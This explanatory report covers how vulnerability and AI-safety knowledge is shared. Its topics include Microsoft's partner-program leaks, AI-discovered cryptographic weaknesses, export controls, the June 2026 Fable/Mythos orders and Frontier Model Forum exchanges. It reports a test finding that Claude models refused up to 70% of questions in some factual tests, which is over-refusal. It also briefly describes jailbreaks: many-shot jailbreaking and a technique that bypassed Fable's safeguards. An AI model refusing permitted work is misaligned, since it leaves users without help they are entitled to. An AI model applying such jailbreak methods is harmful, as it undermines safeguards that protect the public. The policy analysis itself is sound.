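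Low rediscovery rates favour keeping flaws secret. Ablon adds that the long lives of flaws may mean programs contain so many that fixing one gives only modest protection. An earlier study, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no strong signs that finding and patching flaws made software noticeably better. Herr, however, told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as the first version of the Harvard study suggested, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or more aggressively examine decisions to withhold them.

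A 5.7% yearly chance that outsiders will find and publish a flaw adds up to about 25% over five years.

In the most damaging known case, though, the problem was theft. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, after users had had two months to install the patch, someone used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

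A rediscovery rate would not have predicted the Shadow Brokers' leak. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had previously found only one of five serious flaws in it, though five is far too few for a reliable estimate. An organisation holding a secret has to add the chance of theft to the chance that someone else finds it, and the chance of theft may well be larger.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

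Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, sometimes within hours, and write an exploit while most customers are still waiting to install the update. Security firms can block such attacks in the meantime, but only if they know what to look for.

In 2008 Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws before the patches come out. Many members have also received proof-of-concept code, which lets them check that their products recognise a real attack. Members sign non-disclosure agreements, must sell defensive products and may not sell attack tools. Microsoft gives some members a day's notice and more trusted ones up to two weeks.

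This is the closest real test of sharing safety-critical methods with partly trusted partners. The members compete with one another and with Microsoft's own security business. Some answer to governments that spy on Microsoft's customers. Defenders can use the code that members receive to protect people, but attackers can use it to harm them, and the same would be true of an AI lab's list of working attacks.

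The program's first known leak was in 2012. An Italian researcher, Luigi Auriemma, had found a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and Microsoft released a patch on 13 March. Within days, code that could crash unpatched computers appeared on a Chinese website. The code contained data that Auriemma recognised as his own and what looked like a Microsoft case number. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, saying the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

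The firm could be expelled because the code carried recognisable marks. A leaker who had read the code, understood the flaw and written a new exploit would have been much harder to catch. The leak did limited harm, since it became public after the patch and the code only crashed computers.

The evidence of a leak was weaker in 2021. Attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, by early January. Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to some members on 23 February, and a much larger wave of attacks began around 28 February, two days before the patch. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled Microsoft's code. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members, though it didn't publicly accuse them. The January attacks began before members received the code, so someone must have already found or stolen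 the flaws, and that person or group might also have been the source for the later wave.

China then changed its law to require makers of network products, from September 2021, to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The law encourages others who find flaws to report them too, and forbids them to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Late in 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, software built into thousands of other programs, to the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

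Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shared reports with organisations connected to China's intelligence services. The 48-hour reporting duty applies to makers, so it may not strictly cover a security firm that learns about a flaw in somebody else's product. But other Chinese laws require companies to assist the intelligence services when asked, and a non-disclosure agreement with Microsoft does not release them from that duty. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also makes manufacturers report flaws quickly, but only ones that attackers are already exploiting.

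### SharePoint in July 2025

SharePoint is a Microsoft product that organisations use to store and share documents. The flaws that attackers used in 2025 affected copies running on customers' own servers.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | A Vietnamese researcher breaks into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin and gives Microsoft the details |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft sends details to three groups of program members |
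| 7 July | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which turn out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | Large-scale attacks begin, with variants that get past the patches |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency patches |

Eye Security, the Dutch firm that first noticed the large-scale attacks, counted more than 400 victim organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. Officials said the damage there was small. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and said two of them worked for the state, but China denied involvement.

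The dates show that somebody had working knowledge of the flaws before the public patch, but not where that knowledge came from. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro published the dates on which program members received their warnings, and he thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation. Trend Micro is itself a member, and its Zero Day Initiative ran the Berlin contest. Microsoft said it would investigate.

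The suspicion is reasonable, because a member that received the details on 24 June and told its government within 48 hours would have given that government a 12-day start. But attackers could also have found the flaws independently, especially once the contest had shown that SharePoint could be hacked, or stolen the details from Microsoft or the researcher. ProPublica reported that Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain SharePoint. They are another possible source of a leak, though ProPublica found no evidence that they had leaked anything.

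Even a proven leak might explain only a small part of the damage. The mass attacks began ten days after Microsoft's first patches, so attackers had time to study the patches and find the gaps. If those patches had been complete, a leak on 7 July would have mattered far less.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a general written description when the patch comes out. Microsoft didn't announce that any of them had done anything wrong.

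This change addresses the problem of divided loyalties. Microsoft no longer has to guess which Chinese firms would resist pressure from their government, because none of them holds the secret in advance. However, those firms' customers, including hospitals and foreign companies in China, get protection later. The change also doesn't protect against a careless member in another country or a spy inside a trusted member.

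It will be hard to tell whether the change works. The program had three known or suspected leaks in its first 17 years, about one every six years, so several years without a leak would prove little. With this many recipients, an occasional leak is also likely even if each recipient is very reliable.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In late 2026, AI labs had to decide whom to tell about flaws that no software maker could patch. Much of the internet relies on two methods of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knew, impractical to reverse. In RSA, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product takes far too long. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, chosen to resist future quantum computers.

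The labs had published earlier results openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers no targets.

Other results stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer.

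On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected signs that people outside the labs and the US government also knew. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and British officials confirmed that the discovery existed.

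In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the official US post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

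This is a much better case for a sanitised warning than Churchill's message to Stalin, because the remedy already exists and a bank can adopt it without knowing anything about the weakness. But Prince's advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk would also help a foreign code-breaker choose what to study.

The companies' discoveries suggest that secrets of this kind may not last long. Two labs made such discoveries separately within months of each other, though it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Both also had powerful unreleased models that few others could match.

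Accounts of what the NSA asked for come mostly from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that the government asked the labs to pause this research, partly because it feared that China might steal the results, and that it isn't clear whether all of them complied. But sources in a Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three labs had paused, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google nearly stopping its cryptography research in November. The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause.

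The same Reuters sources said the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

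A compulsory first look would resemble the Chinese rule that led Microsoft to restrict its program, although it would cover a much narrower subject. Foreign partners of American labs would then worry, as Microsoft does about Chinese firms, that a flaw they report in confidence will reach an intelligence service that might want to use it. The NSA did warn the public in this case, but it would have to decide again with each new weakness, and outsiders would learn only about the ones it chose to disclose.

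Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that researchers who find a weakness in encryption should coordinate with governments and delay publication when defenders need time, but she opposes slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She reasons that people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. If careful researchers stop looking, an adversary may find the next weakness first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

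The strength of the argument depends on how quickly others would find the same things. Suppose the world needs two years to replace its encryption. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds and publishes a given weakness in that time is about 11%. If AI has raised the rate to 50% a year (an invented figure), the chance is 75%. At the lower rate, a pause could keep a dangerous result from existing anywhere a thief might reach it. At the higher rate, it would mostly delay when defenders learned about the weakness.

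Labs also have to weigh the NSA's fear of theft against Goldwasser's fear of falling behind. If a lab's security is poor, an adversary may soon learn of every weakness the lab finds, and the leak of EternalBlue shows that even the NSA couldn't keep its exploits safe. A lab can continue its research and still reduce that risk by letting fewer people see the results and keeping the work off ordinary company networks.

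With encryption, delay causes a harm that it doesn't cause with most software flaws. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2028 will protect the records it sends after that, but not the ones someone copied in 2026.

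## What do export controls do to defensive knowledge?

The NSA and the AI labs have had to negotiate over who may see new code-breaking results. The US government can instead require a licence for many other kinds of technical knowledge, because export law covers information as well as goods.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, also cover software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending a drawing, giving a training course or making a telephone call can therefore count as an export.

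### Exports that never leave the building

If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its US office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign. For a San Francisco lab, explaining a controlled method to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa may require the same licence as emailing it to Bangalore. AI labs employ many researchers from abroad, so a control on a method can stop some of a lab's own staff from working on it.

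A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that seeing an item briefly, or merely being able to access it, may not count as a release. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A foreign employee in America can therefore use a finished program more freely than she can study its design.

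These rules exclude published information and fundamental research, which together cover a lot of knowledge. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* currently exempts unclassified technology once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a website. It also exempts a draft that an author sends to a foreign co-author or reviewer, intending to publish it. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons.

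### Legal to publish, illegal to email

Suppose a lab writes a guide to building exploits that avoid detection. It needs a licence to email the guide to a government laboratory in Beijing that wants to train its staff. But if the lab puts the guide on a public website, the Beijing laboratory can download it without anyone needing a licence.

American export controls exempt published information and fundamental research, partly because the law strongly protects the freedom to publish and partly because a licence requirement for something anyone can download would stop nobody. But these exemptions don't help a lab that considers a method too dangerous to publish and wants to share it with one foreign partner. A non-disclosure agreement would make a leak less likely, but a method shared under one is neither published nor fundamental research. The law therefore makes it easiest to share with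 everyone or with no foreigners, and requires the most paperwork for the selective sharing that Karnofsky and others recommend.

Publication removes the need for an export licence, except currently for some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns on computer-controlled machines. The encryption exception is left over from a long dispute.

### Encryption in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s the United States regulated the export of encryption software as a munition, like tanks and missiles. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) records that an order of 15 November 1996 led to the software's transfer to the Commerce Department's list. The department's regulations usually excluded publicly available software, but they still covered controlled encryption software that was publicly available, according to the rules reprinted in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a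 handout from an association of research universities.

US export controls required a licence to send the source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, abroad on a disk, but printed books were exempt. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of the code from books that had left the United States legally and turned them back into a working program.

Companies could easily get permission to export a product only if its encryption was weak. For much of the decade the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing ten million keys a second could try them all in about 30 hours, but it would need about a trillion trillion years for the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States. In 1995 a French researcher broke one 40-bit message from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and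 a few larger machines.

US export controls on encryption, meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, still left Americans exposed 15 years after the government relaxed them. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review. By then the weak versions were in wide use online. Many web servers kept accepting them for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and servers into using them. When the researchers announced this attack, called FREAK, more than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. They demonstrated it on the NSA's public website.

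It is harder to say how much the controls delayed adversaries. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them, partly to give intelligence agencies time to adapt. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The count shows that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, but not whether they adopted it later or less widely than they would have if American companies had been free to sell it.

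Export controls on encryption probably did little against governments that could write their own software from textbooks. They may have done more to delay strong encryption in ordinary browsers and email, where most people use whatever encryption comes with the product. That delay would have helped an agency that reads a lot of ordinary traffic, but it also helped thieves.

### When explaining a flaw became an export

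The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on a list of goods and technologies to control. Each country then writes the list into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that authoritarian governments were using European spyware against dissidents, the group added controls related to "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes data or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions.

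The controls cover tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out. The drafters apparently hoped to catch spyware sellers this way without treating their victims as exporters for carrying an infected phone across a border. But someone who explains exactly how to exploit a flaw is also explaining how to develop intrusion software.

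In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country but Canada, with almost no exceptions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence to show its maker how an attack worked. A company with engineers in three countries might have needed one to discuss such a flaw internally. The proposal drew almost 300 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2022). Many commenters feared that it would discourage "white hat" research (Learn Export Compliance, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*).

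The United States didn't adopt the proposal, but other countries had already put the controls into law. A phone-hacking contest in Tokyo was held to get flaws to the companies that could fix them. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from the contest because of the legal complications.

American negotiators went back to Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members agreed to three changes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one aimed the controls more narrowly at tools that can be used maliciously, another exempted products limited to basic software updates, and the third exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021.

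Whether an exchange is exempt now depends heavily on its purpose. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry & Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) explains that vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. A lab therefore has a good claim to the exemption if it tells a foreign competitor about an attack so that the competitor can repair its own system, but a much weaker claim if it sends the same material to teach attack techniques.

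The exemption is also broader for knowledge than for tools. Under the wording in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), the control on know-how doesn't apply to vulnerability disclosure, whoever the recipient is. Tools remain controlled, but the Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception lets companies send them to most private recipients without applying for a licence. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that this exception favours disclosure to recipients outside government. A lab could therefore explain an attack to a Chinese government response team that will help fix the flaw, but would generally need a licence to send the team the program that carries out the attack.

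The Entity List can override these distinctions. Exporters need a licence to send the organisations on it almost anything covered by the regulations, even technology that would not otherwise require one. After the United States added Huawei in 2019, the Commerce Department had to issue a special authorisation so that people could tell the company about security flaws in its equipment.

The intrusion-software controls have had some effect on sellers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group had become insolvent in 2022. But a government that loses one supplier can look for another, and the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware abroad with licences from the Israeli government. Criminals don't apply for licences. Prosecutions show that a control can hurt a company that breaks it, but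 they don't show whether the company's customers had to wait for spyware.

### The short life of the rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned computer chips, but it also created the first control on AI model weights. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

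Much like the publication exclusion, the rule exempted model weights that anyone could download. A developer that had not published its weights could have needed a licence to share them with even a single foreign testing institute. The rule probably never covered safeguard classifiers, because they are usually much smaller than the models they protect and take far less computing power to train.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms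 that the regulations no longer have a separate entry for weights.

### The June 2026 orders

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

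The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The stated worry was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

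The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique a narrow trick that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese lab.

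If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable denied China nothing new from this technique. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and badly wanted the block lifted. The tests also can't show what a better jailbreak might have unlocked, which may have worried the government.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. Users of a hosted model send questions and get answers, but never see the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

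The government could answer that access sometimes does transfer technology, as in distillation, where a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the comparison with object code doesn't help the government, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

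The order also hindered defence. Anthropic's foreign researchers couldn't use the models they might have helped to repair. Allied governments, many of which were already relying on Mythos for security work, also lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "trusted" organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable. The government allowed the version with fewer safeguards back first because it knew who would be using it. This was tiered access, but only for American institutions, and foreign allies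 still had to wait.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The export controls therefore led Anthropic to share more of its safety methods with its own government, but did nothing to help it share them abroad.

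### What the rules reach in December 2026

Technology usually needs no export licence if no entry on the control list describes it. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries or organisations on the Entity List, and exports for forbidden uses, such as work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The table applies these rules to material a lab might share privately with a foreign partner. Some of its classifications are judgements, because the entries on intrusion software were not written with AI safeguards in mind.

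| Material | Does export control reach it? |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a flaw, for someone who will fix it | Not under the intrusion-software entries, but the exceptions above still apply |
| General instructions for developing exploits | Yes, though many private recipients need no individual licence |
| Red-teaming tool that generates or delivers exploits | Yes, and the governments of China and Russia need a licence |
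| Prompt that gets a model past its safeguards | Probably not, unless it is part of a tool that breaks into computers |
| Safeguard classifier, monitor for a model's reasoning or test questions | Not under the intrusion-software entries, but the contents may fall under controls on weapons technology |
| Security software with strong encryption | Yes, though exceptions cover most commercial products |
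| Security practice, such as two-person approval | Usually not |
| Use of a hosted model or classifier | Not on BIS's older view, though the June order treated access to two models as an export |
| Model weights | The entry written for them no longer exists |

A lab can't assume that it may share a method just because the method is defensive. Whether a classifier is controlled could depend more on its contents than on its form. For example, a list of signs that someone is building a nuclear weapon might reveal information that nuclear law controls separately.

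The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A joint safety test would probably use less, but a data centre has to add up the computing it provides to all such customers.

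### What a delay is worth

An export control can help defenders even if it only delays an adversary's access to a method. Suppose an adversary will get a new exploit-finding method in four months without a control and in seven months with one, and defenders need six months to fix the flaws it finds. The control then prevents the two months of exposure their systems would otherwise have. If the adversary were five years behind, the defenders would finish in time anyway, so a delay helps most when the lead is short. It helps less if repairs take two years, because the systems would still be exposed for 17 months instead of 20.

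Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that U.S. export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. They may be right, but the example only requires the control to slow the spread. A government may also know more than a lab about who is trying to get a method.

The example assumes that defenders keep working while the rival waits. The first June order did not meet that condition, because it stopped Anthropic's customers worldwide from using the models for defence. The letter of 26 June came closer to meeting it, and a control that let vetted defenders in allied countries keep working would come closer still.

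The argument for delay is also much stronger for attack tools than for safeguards. Withholding an exploit generator from a careless foreign lab for three months gives everyone else time to repair their systems. If a safeguard classifier is withheld instead, the lab's model goes unprotected during that time.

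## What do AI developers share now, and how well is it protected?

Export law rarely restricts sharing safety methods between American labs, except where foreign staff are involved. The largest American developers have had a formal arrangement for this kind of sharing since March 2025.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. All six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

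- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is responsible and how to recognise them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or hacking.

Before the agreement, a lab that found a dangerous flaw had to decide which rivals to warn. In 2024, Anthropic found that models would often answer a forbidden question if the prompt began with hundreds of invented examples of an assistant answering such questions. It warned other developers before publishing the technique, which it called many-shot jailbreaking. The Forum now runs a private channel for such warnings, meant for the teams at each company that work on the problem.

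Recipients may use shared information only for a fixed list of safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company that receives a jailbreak may use it to improve its safeguards, test its models or generate training data to fix the vulnerability, but not to criticize a rival in a sales pitch. The Forum can't easily see what engineers do with an item after reading it, so compliance depends on good faith, as it does with originator control in intelligence work.

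In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects like biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. The Forum did not report in either update how many items members shared, how quickly companies acted on them or whether any leaked.

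The missing figure on leaks matters most, because attackers could use a leaked collection of working jailbreaks until every member had repaired its systems. Even having no known leaks wouldn't prove much yet, since the Forum's agreement is less than two years old and Microsoft's early-warning program for security firms ran for about four years before its first known leak.

xAI, the French company Mistral and all the Chinese developers were still outside in June 2026. The Forum said in February that it would try voluntary sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. The present members can all afford large security teams, so they would probably find some of the shared flaws themselves. A smaller lab outside the group may learn of a flaw only when attackers do. But each new member is another place for a leak, and Chinese members would bring the reporting duties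 that led Microsoft to restrict its program.

### Competition law and liability

When competitors exchange private information, regulators may suspect them of fixing prices or agreeing not to compete. US antitrust law doesn't ban such exchanges outright, and courts usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Telling a rival that a prompt defeats its classifier is fairly safe legally. Agreeing that nobody will launch a model until everyone has fixed the problem is much riskier, because the companies would be jointly deciding what customers can buy.

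Information about capabilities of concern falls somewhere in between. If a lab tells its rivals that its unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack alone, it warns them of a danger but also reveals how advanced the model is. The list of permitted uses doesn't help much, because a rival's managers can't forget this information when they plan their next launch.

The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted clarity on when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public.

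Companies have better legal protection when they share information about ordinary cyber threats. A 2015 federal law exempts this sharing from antitrust law and gives companies some protection from lawsuits over it. But Congress wrote the law with attacks on computers in mind. It clearly covers a malicious program, but it may not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas, because the prompt doesn't break into anything. The law also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time.

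Receiving a warning can also create liability, so a company's lawyers might prefer that it never receive one. If the company learns of a flaw on Monday and somebody exploits it on Friday, a court may ask what the company did in between.

The Forum also worries that voluntary sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. For example, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The Forum wants near-misses and other minor incidents to stay mainly in voluntary channels, where it expects engineers to talk more freely. They probably would, but regulators and the public would hear less about near-misses, and the Forum's members have an obvious interest in that outcome.

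### Copying a model through its answers

The competition problem is sharper with distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each lab can see only the accounts on its own service, but if several labs shared account information, they might find the same payment card or network behind accounts on all their services.

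Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of distillation through the Forum. Meserole didn't mention this sharing when testifying in June, but said that legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Meserole argues that distillation is a safety problem because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model for download, anyone can use those abilities. But the labs also lose money when a rival cheaply copies their work, and large companies helping one another shut out cheaper competitors is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The labs could reduce the antitrust risk by sharing only technical signs of fraud and letting each company decide for itself which accounts to close.

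Some defences against distillation would be easy to share. When Anthropic's Fable 5 works through a task, another model rewrites many of its intermediate remarks as shorter paraphrases, so a copier gets less to train on. Knowing how the paraphrasing works doesn't give a copier the original text, so Anthropic loses little by explaining it. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), says that the paraphrasing and a similar defence clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology. Anthropic doesn't yet consider them highly robust.

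### Cross-testing, a nuclear classifier and open tools

Developers and governments also share outside the Forum, in ways that differ a great deal in what the recipient gets.

| Channel | What changed hands | Who received it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing, 2025 | Access to released models, then test results | OpenAI and Anthropic, from each other | No unreleased models |
| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | Signs of weapons-related talk in one direction, artificial prompts and classifier results in the other | Anthropic and the NNSA | Secrecy rules, and no real user data |
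| Inspect, since 2024 | Software for building and running tests | Anyone | None on the software |
| Project Glasswing, since April 2026 | Use of a model that finds software flaws | About 200 selected organisations by June 2026 | Use over a network only, and security requirements to meet |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results together in August. Each ran its own safety tests, so neither had to hand over its methods. Both relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

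Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers. A competitor has a good reason to look hard for faults, though it may also design tests that suit its own models.

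Commercial rivalry nearly disrupted this work. A few weeks before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so they didn't cover its newest model.

The nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries and raised no false alarms, but the test used only a few hundred artificial prompts. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, a test with 200 harmless prompts would still show no false alarms about 82% of the time. At those rates, in a million real conversations, ten of them about building a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 1,000. This is one reason the second check Anthropic added matters so much.

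Anthropic had planned to share the nuclear classifier through the Forum. The Forum's 2026 updates describe resources on biological and cyber risks but don't mention the classifier, so it is unclear whether any other lab uses it.

Inspect, at the other extreme, is free software that the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024. Anyone can use it to give a model a set of tasks, run the model in a sealed-off environment and score the results. The institute keeps its most sensitive tests private, so labs and outside testers can use the same framework and compare results without seeing the questions that would be less useful if they leaked.

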